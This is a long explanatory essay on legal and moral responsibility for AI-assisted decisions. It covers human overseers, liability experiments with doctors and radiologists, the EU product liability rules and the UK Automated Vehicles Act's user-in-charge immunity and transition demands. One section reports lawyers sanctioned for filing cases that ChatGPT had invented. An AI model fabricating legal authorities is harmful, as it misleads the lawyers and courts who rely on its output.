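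Matthias considers human review only briefly. In a footnote he dismisses the "trivial solution" of having an expert verify every output and take responsibility for it, because nobody would need the machine if such an expert were available. In his conclusion he adds that expert supervision is impossible in a growing number of situations, either in principle, for instance because the machine works too fast to follow, or for economic reasons. He overlooks that an agency can still save money with the machine while paying an official to review every case, if she spends only two minutes on each. But she may then have no more control over the errors than the lift's manufacturer had.

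### Is someone upstream responsible?

One reply to Matthias is that whoever chose to start the machine kept control of it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander can be morally to blame for what an autonomous weapon does, because he could have prevented it by leaving the weapon switched off. This answers the objection about control better than the one about knowledge. A caretaker who switches on the lifts in the morning could also have left them off, but he hardly deserves blame if a fault he could not have foreseen traps someone inside.

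The reply is much stronger if the person who starts the system knows how often it fails. Suppose tests show that 5% of an agency's automated refusals are wrong, and the director launches the system with no way to find the wrong ones. She knows that about 500 of every 10,000 refusals will be wrong, though she can't predict which claimants will suffer. Matthias denies that such statistics help assign responsibility, since they don't guarantee that any particular output is right. Yet people are regularly blamed for risks they knowingly impose on others. A restaurant owner who knows that one meal in twenty is contaminated can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know which one. If the director never tested the system, she could have learned its error rate by doing so.

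This suggests that true responsibility gaps are rare in decisions about people. They arise only if everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable. Matthias's argument is also weaker for systems that stop learning before they go into use, because an organisation can test them on past cases first.

More often, several people are responsible and nobody can work out who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible for what went wrong. Goetze adds that large teams build these systems and large organisations run them, so each person's contribution may be tiny. Better records can help an investigator trace those contributions, but the investigator will not find a culprit if everyone behaved reasonably.

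Society can also tolerate some gaps in responsibility. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a delay of 20 minutes, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost. An agency could treat its unforeseeable errors the same way if it quickly compensated the people affected. That is harder to accept if the agency saved money by not looking for the errors.

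Goetze wants the people who build and run a system to take responsibility for it even if they do not deserve blame, much as parents do when their child breaks a neighbour's window. They should explain its decisions, apologise for its mistakes and correct them, and replace the system if they cannot explain it. This would give the claimant somebody to talk to. But an agency could easily delegate the apologies to the official with two minutes per case, who can neither explain the score nor replace the system.

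### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to prevent responsibility gaps from the start. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not sufficient, since a person who pushes a button whenever a light comes on may have too little information to control anything. They also argue that the controller does not have to be close to the event. Their account sets two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

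Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If those facts changed in a way that mattered, the outcome should change too. A system can give right answers and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by checking for snow in the background. It did well in tests, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

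A fraud score that counts frequent changes of address against people has the same defect. It may be right about most claimants and still give someone who kept moving because of a flood the same score as a fraudster. Tracking applies to the people and the machine together, so an official could repair the defect by learning of the flood and reversing the refusal, but not if the official sees only the score.

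The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the developers know that the score misjudges people who move often, but assume that officials will catch the mistakes. The officials know that they answer for the refusals, but believe that the score is almost never wrong. In that case, no one meets both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between a weapon's programmers and its commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap.

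The account has limits as a guide for an agency. An organisation that knowingly uses a bad score to cut spending could satisfy both conditions, because the system would be doing what its managers wanted, and they would be in control and fully to blame. Someone must also decide whose reasons the system should track and how reliably. A finance minister and a claimant may accept the same definition but disagree about whether the score meets it. The person who satisfies the tracing condition may be a director who never sees an individual claim. She can answer for choosing the system, but perhaps not for a particular refusal.

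### Does appointing an overseer close the gap?

An overseer closes a responsibility gap only if she meets the conditions for responsibility that nobody met before. An official who has the reasons for the score, the payroll records and twenty minutes could prevent the wrong refusal, and she deserves blame if she carelessly confirms it. If she has only the score and two minutes, the agency has named someone to blame without giving her the means to prevent the error, and she may become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

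A nominal overseer can even make a gap more likely. Developers have less reason to look for errors if they expect an official to find them, and a director can tell herself that somebody has reviewed every refusal.

A good overseer does not take responsibility away from anyone else. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* allows several people to be responsible at once, so if the overseer and the deployer both had the power, knowledge and freedom to deal with a risk, both are responsible for it. A director who chose a bad system is still to blame for choosing it, however careless the official overseeing it was.

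### Five kinds of legal responsibility

Legal responsibility takes several forms, and they fall on different people. The table uses the law of England and Wales, except for the regulatory duties, which come from the EU's AI Act.

| Kind | Who bears it | What has to be shown | The official with two minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory duty | The provider or deployer | A breach of the rules | No personal fine |
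| Negligence | Whoever failed to take reasonable care | A duty of care, a breach of it, and damage that the breach caused | Unlikely to be liable |
| Employer's liability for employees | The employer | A wrong by the employee, closely connected with the job | Usually arises only if she is liable herself |
| Professional discipline | A member of a regulated profession | Misconduct or unfitness to practise | Only if she belongs to one, though her employer may discipline her |
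| Crime | The offender, sometimes a company | An offence, usually including serious fault | Very unlikely |

Article 26 of the AI Act places duties on the deployer, and the Act contains no fine for an employee who oversees a system badly. But a deployer can be a person as well as an organisation. A self-employed doctor who uses a high-risk system in her practice could be both deployer and overseer, and a regulator could fine her for failing in the deployer's duties.

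A claimant who wants compensation from the official would also have to show that the official owed them a duty of care. In the 1980s the Court of Appeal held in *Jones v Department of Employment* that an official who decided a claim for unemployment benefit owed the claimant no such duty, partly because the claimant could appeal. A patient is in a much better position, because doctors owe their patients a duty of care.

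Criminal law usually comes closest to requiring the control and knowledge that moral responsibility depends on. English prosecutors who charge a doctor with gross negligence manslaughter after a patient dies must prove that there was a serious and obvious risk of death and that the doctor's conduct was bad enough to be criminal. By contrast, an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without being at fault itself.

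### The doctor who follows or rejects the machine

A doctor who uses a system that recommends treatments can be sued for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. Few such cases have reached judgment, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors.

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a doctor who asked an AI system what dose of a chemotherapy drug to give a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommended either the standard dose or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating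 means less risk of liability.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new groups of Americans and Germans. It included 248 German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
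|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| High dose | High dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| High dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose | High dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The second figure for the German doctors appears in the article as 60.07, evidently a misprint.

Legal scholars had feared that a doctor would increase her risk of liability by following unusual advice from an AI. These participants judged such a doctor about as harshly as one who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose. They judged most harshly the doctor who gave the high dose after the AI had recommended the standard one, but she had departed from ordinary practice as well as from the AI's advice.

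The effect of the AI's advice is easier to see when the treatment stays the same. In 2020, members of the American public rated the doctor who gave the standard dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended that dose than if it had advised against it. In 2023 the difference was 0.42 points. The original pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the doctor gained only about a third as much from agreeing with the AI. The two studies used different recruitment firms, so the smaller difference may not reflect a change in public opinion.

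Experiments on radiologists' liability found a larger penalty for disagreement. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, so agreeing with a wrong output was far from a complete defence. Nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

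When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often it made this kind of error cut the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study of 282 mock jurors, published in March 2026, in which it also mattered when the radiologist read the scan. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty if he read it only once, after the AI had flagged it. This fell to 53% if he had also read it before the AI flagged it, although he missed the bleed on both readings.

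Real jurors would also hear experts from both sides and discuss the evidence, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. But if the pattern holds in court, it discourages radiologists from disagreeing with the AI, even though hospitals need reviewers who will do so when it is wrong. A radiologist who wrongly rejects a correct alarm has the AI's answer used against him, but he gets no credit from a jury for rightly rejecting a false one, because the patient is unharmed and nobody sues. It is therefore safer for him to order more tests whenever the AI flags a scan, which costs patients money and causes them worry.

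### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

*Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) argues that clinicians in England and Wales may absorb liability for systems they barely control, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a computer chip. In the paper's example, software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and she can only accept its recommendation or replace it with her own. Guidance for the National Health Service in England nevertheless requires a professional to make the final decision and warns that she may be legally accountable for it.

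Patients have practical reasons to sue over the doctor's conduct rather than the developer's. To win against the developer under product liability law, a patient has to find and prove a defect in the software, which requires expensive experts. Software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A claim about the doctor's negligence needs less evidence, and her employer can pay the damages. The doctor could seek a contribution from the developer, but she would have to prove that the developer was also liable, and its contract may exclude such claims.

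*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that it matters who is at fault even if the hospital pays, because a lawsuit still harms the clinician professionally and personally. It adds that developers who expect never to be liable have little incentive to make their systems better than profit requires. Developers also face no discipline comparable to a professional regulator's power to remove a poor doctor from practice.

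Lawton and colleagues predict this from the structure of the law and do not show that courts already treat doctors this way. A doctor is negligent only if she fails to take reasonable care, so one who sensibly follows a well-tested tool has a defence. The hospital also owes patients its own duty of care, and a patient could sue it for failing to train staff to use the software, for example. But a claim about systemic failures is harder to prove than one about a decision a doctor signed. Lawton and colleagues would prefer software that predicts the results of each treatment and leaves the doctor and patient to choose, because it is fairer to hold a doctor responsible for a choice she understands.

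### The lawyer who files invented cases

A lawyer who files a chatbot's invented citations is much easier to blame, because she has both control and the means of knowing. She can look up each case in a legal database and find out within minutes whether it exists, and she can delete a citation without anyone's permission. She is also trained to make these checks and has a duty not to mislead the court.

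In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York in 2023 fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the filing without checking his colleague's citations. The lawyer who signed was in effect a reviewer, and he could have looked up the cases before signing. The judge also objected that the lawyers had stood by the cases after their opponents and the court questioned whether they existed.

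The High Court in England dealt with two similar matters together in June 2025. In one, a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their professional regulators and warned that false citations could in serious cases lead to contempt proceedings or criminal prosecution. It blamed a junior barrister but also asked whether her supervisors had done their job.

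Some checks by lawyers are harder. Suppose software sorts 50,000 documents for a lawsuit, and the lawyer has a week to decide which ones to disclose. She cannot read them all, and the software may have marked an important email irrelevant. Her position is closer to the radiologist's. It is fair to hold her responsible for how she tested the software and sampled its results, but not for every document it missed.

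### Suing the maker

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for some people to claim against the maker of a system instead of its overseer. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

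The maker is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not at fault. It can therefore owe compensation for behaviour it could not have predicted. This solves part of Matthias's problem, because the injured person is compensated even if nobody deserves blame. Courts must consider a system's ability to keep learning after release. The maker can also be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety, as long as the product remains under its control.

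Claimants also get help with proof. If a patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer may contest these presumptions.

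A wrong output does not by itself prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and nobody is entitled to expect a diagnostic tool to always be right. A developer might argue that its tool was safe because a doctor was supposed to check every result. The patient could answer that defectiveness under the directive depends partly on reasonably foreseeable use, and that it is foreseeable that hurried doctors will accept the tool's recommendations. If both a defect and a doctor's carelessness caused the injury, the patient can still claim full compensation from the developer, which may then seek a share from the hospital.

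The directive does not release the doctor from liability, and it does little for people who lose only money. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not let a claimant recover benefits she wrongly lost, or let a loan applicant who was wrongly refused recover the cost of borrowing elsewhere.

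The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, could have helped people seeking damages for a careless refusal. It was meant to ease claims against anyone, including a deployer, whose fault led an AI system to cause harm. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants therefore still depend on national law, and usually have to use records held by the organisation to prove who was careless.

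## Who answers when an automated vehicle breaks the law or crashes?

Responsibility depends mainly on whether the human had to watch the road. If a car only assists its driver, the driver must supervise it and stays liable for what it does, though a court may hold the manufacturer partly liable too. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes an immunity, not yet in force, that will free the person in the driving seat from criminal liability for how a car drives if it legally counts as self-driving. A company will answer to the regulator instead.

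### Assistance and self-driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must supervise it constantly. At level 3, the human may stop watching in certain conditions but must take over when the car signals them to. At levels 4 and 5, the car can bring itself to safety without human help. British law does not use these levels, but Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* compares its "user-in-charge" features to level 3 and its "no-user-in-charge" features to levels 4 and 5.

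The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a self-driving test instead. A vehicle passes if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can use that feature to do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". So a car that needs an attentive driver fails, even if it drives better than most people. Uber's 2018 test car, which relied on a safety driver, would also have failed. According to the official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), "legally" means that the risk of a traffic infraction has to be acceptably low, though it need not be zero.

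Drivers need to know whether their car can drive itself, and product names have not always made this clear. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", for example, requires constant supervision. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, reports that the company has renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. From 7 January 2027, British law will reserve terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) warns that misleading marketing can make drivers think they don't need to watch the road. Businesses that break the rule risk a fine, and those responsible risk up to two years in prison.

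### Benavides v. Tesla

A driver who wrongly relies on an assistance system can share the blame with its maker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light, ran off the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he accepted fault.

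McGee settled separately. Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot's design was defective and that the company had not warned drivers adequately. One of their complaints was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

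The jury judged Tesla's conduct more harshly than the percentages suggest, since more than four-fifths of the roughly $243 million it ordered Tesla to pay is punitive damages. The split seems reasonable, because McGee could have seen the junction and braked if he had left the phone on the floor, and Tesla had years to limit where Autopilot worked. McGee's carelessness did not shield Tesla from liability, as it might have if he had been a complete moral crumple zone.

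The trial judge refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal, so the award may not be final. The case also concerns only driver assistance, and a driver who looked for his phone in a car that legally counted as self-driving might have done nothing wrong.

### What the company answers for

Under the British Act, every authorised vehicle must have an Authorised Self-Driving Entity, the company that answers for how the vehicle drives. This could be the manufacturer, the software producer or another suitable party (Milligan, 2024, *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). The company must be competent, financially sound and of good repute. It has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test, so its duties do not end when the car is sold.

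If a self-driving car runs a red light, the Act treats the vehicle as having committed a "traffic infraction", meaning something that would be an offence if a person had been driving. The regulator can order the company to correct the problem, order it to provide redress to other road users, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, but no court convicts the company of running the light. Because an authorisation can cover a whole type of vehicle, losing it could stop thousands of cars from driving themselves.

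The difference is harder to accept if the car kills someone. A human who kills by dangerous driving can go to prison, but a flaw in the software may lead only to regulatory sanctions. The company and its senior managers can be prosecuted if they withheld safety information from the regulator or gave it false information, and the company may be guilty of corporate manslaughter if there were gross failures by its management. A bereaved family could reasonably find this inadequate. Prosecuting the person in the driving seat would be no better, because the law allowed them to look away.

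The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of crashes without assigning blame, much as inspectors already do for aircraft and trains. Their reports should make it easier to find design faults that might not emerge in the trial of one driver.

### What the user-in-charge is immune from

A user-in-charge is someone in a self-driving vehicle who is in position to control it but is not controlling it. Section 47 of the Act provides that this person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. The immunity covers the vehicle's speed, steering, signals and lights, and extends to penalty charges.

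The immunity can also protect users after they take the wheel. Suppose the car drifts into a bus lane and then hands over control, and the user leaves the lane as soon as it is safe. She was driving for the last few seconds of the offence, but the car caused it, so she keeps her immunity unless her driving fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

Section 48 sets out four exceptions. The user-in-charge can be liable:

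- for what happens after a transition demand has run out. A transition demand is the vehicle's timed request that she take control, and the time it allows is the transition period.
- for where the car is parked or stopped, if she voluntarily leaves it there
- for an unpaid toll or charge, such as London's congestion charge
- if the feature is operating outside its authorised locations or circumstances because she tampered with the car's equipment, or knew that somebody else had.

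Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for every other purpose. She needs a licence, must not be disqualified and must stay within the alcohol and drug limits. She must be awake and in the driving seat, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). She does not have to watch the road, so she may watch a film on the car's built-in screen, which will switch off if the car issues a transition demand. She must not use her phone. If she climbs into the back seat, her duties continue until somebody else takes charge or the self-driving feature is off.

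A new offence applies to a user who engages a car's automated driving feature when a competent and careful user would have seen that the car's condition made it dangerous. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the dangerous condition causes a death. Punishing the user fits the ordinary conditions for blame, because she could have inspected the car before she handed over the driving.

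A defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and, under section 51, that a transition period had not already run out. The evidence for both is mostly in the car's data, which she may be unable to read and the company may be reluctant to release. The Law Commissions, whose report led to the Act, recommended that vehicles record at least when the feature goes on or off, when the car issues a transition demand, and when it detects a collision. They had insurance claims in mind, but a defendant would need the same records. Without ready access to them, she could lose an immunity she was entitled to.

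She is better protected against changes she could not have known about. If the government suspends her car's authorisation overnight and she sets off the next morning unaware, she keeps the immunity as long as nobody could reasonably have expected her to know.

### A transition demand, second by second

Suppose a woman is watching a film while her car drives itself along a motorway. The car detects roadworks ahead that it cannot handle and gives her ten seconds to take over. The table shows how the Act would apply to her if something went wrong at different moments.

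| Time from the demand | What happens | Is she criminally liable? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds before | The car cuts in front of a van | No |
| 4 seconds after | The car breaks the speed limit while she puts down her coffee | No |
| 7 seconds after | She took over a second earlier and is now following a lorry too closely | Yes, unless the car put her there and a careful driver could not yet have dropped back |
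| 13 seconds after | She has not responded, and the car has stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on, as its authorisation allows | She can be |
| 13 seconds after | She has not responded, and the car swerves across two lanes and hits a motorcycle | No, if the swerve breached the requirement to deal safely with a user who does not respond |

The woman may use all ten seconds to prepare. During that time, the car has to keep driving safely and legally, as section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* envisages. If it speeds four seconds in, the company is responsible, even though she has heard the alarm and done nothing yet.

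When the period ends, the car must alert her again, and she loses her immunity even if she has not touched the wheel. According to the Department for Transport, she is then responsible for the consequences of not taking over. So if the car stops as designed and blocks the motorway, prosecutors could charge her over the obstruction. However, section 49 does not treat her as having caused the car's behaviour if she did not in fact cause it, so they would probably have to base their case on her failure to respond.

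If she blames the car for not acting safely when she didn't respond, her task in court is easier. She only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt. This is sensible, because a user who is asleep or panicking cannot control how the car stops.

Police orders can also lead to a transition demand. An officer who wants the car to pull over can signal to the vehicle itself. If the car has a user-in-charge, it may respond by immediately issuing a transition demand and then relaying the officer's order to her. She must obey the order once she takes control or the transition period ends, whichever comes first.

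### How quickly can people take over?

The Act sets no minimum length for the transition period, but requires it to be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision, sets a minimum of ten seconds. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 313 metres in that time.

Most people in experiments put their hands on the wheel or their foot on the brake much sooner. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People responded later when they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and sooner when the situation was urgent.

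The average response time is a poor test of whether a deadline is fair, because the law has to work for slow users as well. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The typical driver needed about six seconds when reading and less when not. This range shows that some people will miss a ten-second deadline unless the alarm makes clear that it matters. The slowest driver may not have needed 26 seconds, however, since drivers with no emergency in front of them may choose to take their time.

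Drivers may not drive well immediately after taking back control. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. A user who takes over after three seconds could therefore lose her immunity for new mistakes while she is still working out what the traffic is doing. Section 47 helps her only with offences that result from something the car did earlier. A court could consider how long a careful and competent driver would need to readjust after watching a film, but the Act does not expressly give her that time.

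Real takeovers may be slower than simulated ones, because participants in a simulator expect the alarm, while a real user may not have heard one for six months. Designers therefore should not rely only on a successful takeover for safety. Requiring the car to cope with a user who never responds matters more for preventing deaths than whether the user has eight seconds or twelve to take over, though the length of that period matters a great deal for whether it is fair to prosecute the user.

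### Journeys with nobody in charge

Some vehicles will have nobody on board who could drive, such as a driverless taxi with a passenger in the back or an empty delivery van. Under the Act, a licensed operator is meant to be responsible for detecting and responding to problems on these journeys. If a taxi stops on a level crossing, the operator has to notice and get help, while the Authorised Self-Driving Entity answers for the software that stopped it there. One company can hold both roles.

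Operators may employ remote assistants to help the vehicle, for instance by identifying an object it can't recognise. The Department for Transport wants the vehicle to keep final responsibility for how it drives, and the assistants to have no safety-critical tasks. A remote driver, who steers and brakes, has a much more demanding role. The department has asked how many vehicles one assistant should support at once. That number will largely determine whether the assistant can pay attention to any of them.

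Using a vehicle with nobody in position to control it will be an offence unless an authorised feature is engaged throughout and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. A person has a defence if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the operator had no licence, which should normally protect taxi passengers.

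### Who pays the injured person?

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a self-driving car's insurer must compensate people injured when the car causes an accident while driving itself. Injured people therefore do not have to wait for the companies to settle whose fault it was. Milligan notes that these provisions have been in force since April 2021. They apply to vehicles that the government recognises as self-driving, so they do not cover driver assistance.

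Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist whose injuries would justify £200,000 in damages. She can claim from the car's insurer without having to find a defect in the software. If she was riding at night without lights, a court might reduce the payment by, say, 20%, to £160,000. The insurer can then try to recover that sum from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer or another driver. The car's user-in-charge can also claim for their own injuries, whereas compulsory insurance usually does not cover the injuries of a driver who crashes an ordinary car through their own fault.

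After a crash, the insurer first has to establish whether the car was driving itself. If the person behind the wheel switched self-driving off two seconds before the collision, their own negligence may decide the case. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats access to the data needed to establish this as one of the most significant unresolved issues for insurers.

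Section 47 refers only to offences, so it does not cover claims for compensation. Milligan reads sections 47 to 49 as also protecting the user-in-charge in civil law, but the wording gives little support for this. In practice the question may rarely matter, since an injured person can claim from the insurer without suing the user-in-charge.

### The immunity is not yet in force

A person behind the wheel in Britain today cannot rely on section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The official text, updated to 12 June 2026, shows no starting date for sections 47 to 52. The government also cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and nobody can be a user-in-charge in an unauthorised vehicle.

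The Department for Transport sought views on the wider framework from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026. It asked whether the law should set a minimum transition period, whether users-in-charge need special training, and what they should be allowed to do while the vehicle drives itself. It had published no formal response by 28 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

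A separate consultation on the safety principles ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026. *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains the draft, which would require vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted. The principles do not cover the handover to a user-in-charge, which the government has left to other rules. The minister's statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026), gives 2027 as the year for submitting the principles to Parliament.

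The government has aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, but that timetable now looks tight. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (October 2026), the industry body techUK expected the remaining consultation only around the turn of the year. After that, the government still has to write the regulations, and manufacturers have to apply for authorisation.

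Some passenger services may start earlier, under a permit scheme in force since 15 May 2026. Companies hope to launch driverless services in London this year. The government grants the permits, but Transport for London must consent (London Assembly Transport Committee, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026). These permits do not bring the user-in-charge's immunity into force.

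### Germany, the United Nations and California

Since 2017, Germany has let drivers turn away from the traffic and the controls while an approved system drives, but it expects more of them than the British Act does. A German driver must remain alert enough to take over without delay when the system issues a demand, or when he should realise from obvious circumstances that it can no longer drive safely. If thick snow starts to cover the road and the car issues no demand, a German driver who keeps reading may be at fault, while a British user-in-charge would have immunity because she has to respond only to a demand.

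The German rule could prevent crashes when a faulty alarm fails to warn the driver. It also makes the driver's legal position less certain, because a court will decide afterwards what should have been obvious to a driver who was, for example, reading a newspaper. Injured people can usually claim compensation from the vehicle's keeper without proving fault. The driver is also liable unless they prove they were not at fault.

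A German law of 2021 requires driverless vehicles to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre remotely. If fallen branches block the lane, for example, the vehicle may send a request to cross a solid white line, which the supervisor approves or rejects. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must respond to its requests and contact the passengers if it stops in an emergency. A careless supervisor can owe compensation, so the vehicle's keeper must insure the supervisor too. The British plan puts the corresponding duties on the licensed operator, which leaves an individual assistant less exposed to liability.

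The UN regulations set technical requirements for manufacturers and leave punishment and compensation to national law. Regulation 157 originally allowed unsupervised lane keeping only up to 60 km/h, but an amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. If the driver ignores a transition demand, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. Regulation 171 covers assistance systems, and drivers who use them remain responsible. Salisbury links Tesla's change of name to the 02 series of amendments to that regulation, which could help the company win approval in the EU and the UK.

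A proposed broader UN regulation on automated driving would require manufacturers to maintain a safety management system, argue with evidence that their vehicles are safe, and report on how those vehicles perform in use. In June 2026 the British government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if adopted. The draft contains no minimum transition period, so each manufacturer would have to justify its own. That could suit different designs better than a fixed ten seconds, but regulators would have to recognise when a period is too short for a user absorbed in a film.

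California first addressed the narrower problem of whom to ticket. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can investigate and restrict the company's permit.

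The notice is not itself a fine, so the company may pay nothing for an isolated illegal turn, while a human driver would usually be fined. But 50 notices about the same junction would give the department good evidence of a software fault, and one correction could stop every car in the fleet from repeating the turn.

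## Would the rules for automated vehicles suit decisions about people?

Some of the rules would suit decisions about people. A law could require a benefits agency to get approval for its scoring system, take responsibility for the system's errors, and compensate claimants without proof of fault. The human's immunity is harder to apply to a reviewer, because British law will give it to people who do not have to watch the road, whereas an agency appoints a reviewer to catch mistakes.

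### The two sets of rules compared

The table compares Britain's vehicle scheme, most of which is not yet in force, with the usual position for decisions about people in Britain and the EU.

| Feature | Automated vehicles | Decisions about people | Could it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | The government authorises a vehicle or a type of vehicle | Rare; under the EU's AI Act, most providers assess their own high-risk systems | Yes, where people agree on what a right decision is |
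| A named company that answers | One Authorised Self-Driving Entity for each vehicle | Provider and deployer have separate duties | Yes |
| Immunity for the human | The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives | No general immunity | Only on conditions |
| A timed warning | The transition demand | Reviewers usually have to notice errors unprompted | Yes, for errors the system can detect |
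| A safe fallback | The car must cope if the user does not respond | Often none, so the system's output stands | Yes, but the safe outcome varies |
| Licensed operators | Required for journeys with nobody in charge | No licence specifically for running a decision system | Partly |
| Incident investigation | Inspectors look for causes without assigning blame | Regulators, courts or a public inquiry, usually after complaints | Yes, if inspectors also search for errors |
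| Compensation without proof of fault | The insurer pays first | An appeal can restore a benefit, but claims for further losses usually need proof of fault | Yes, where the person had a right to what they lost |

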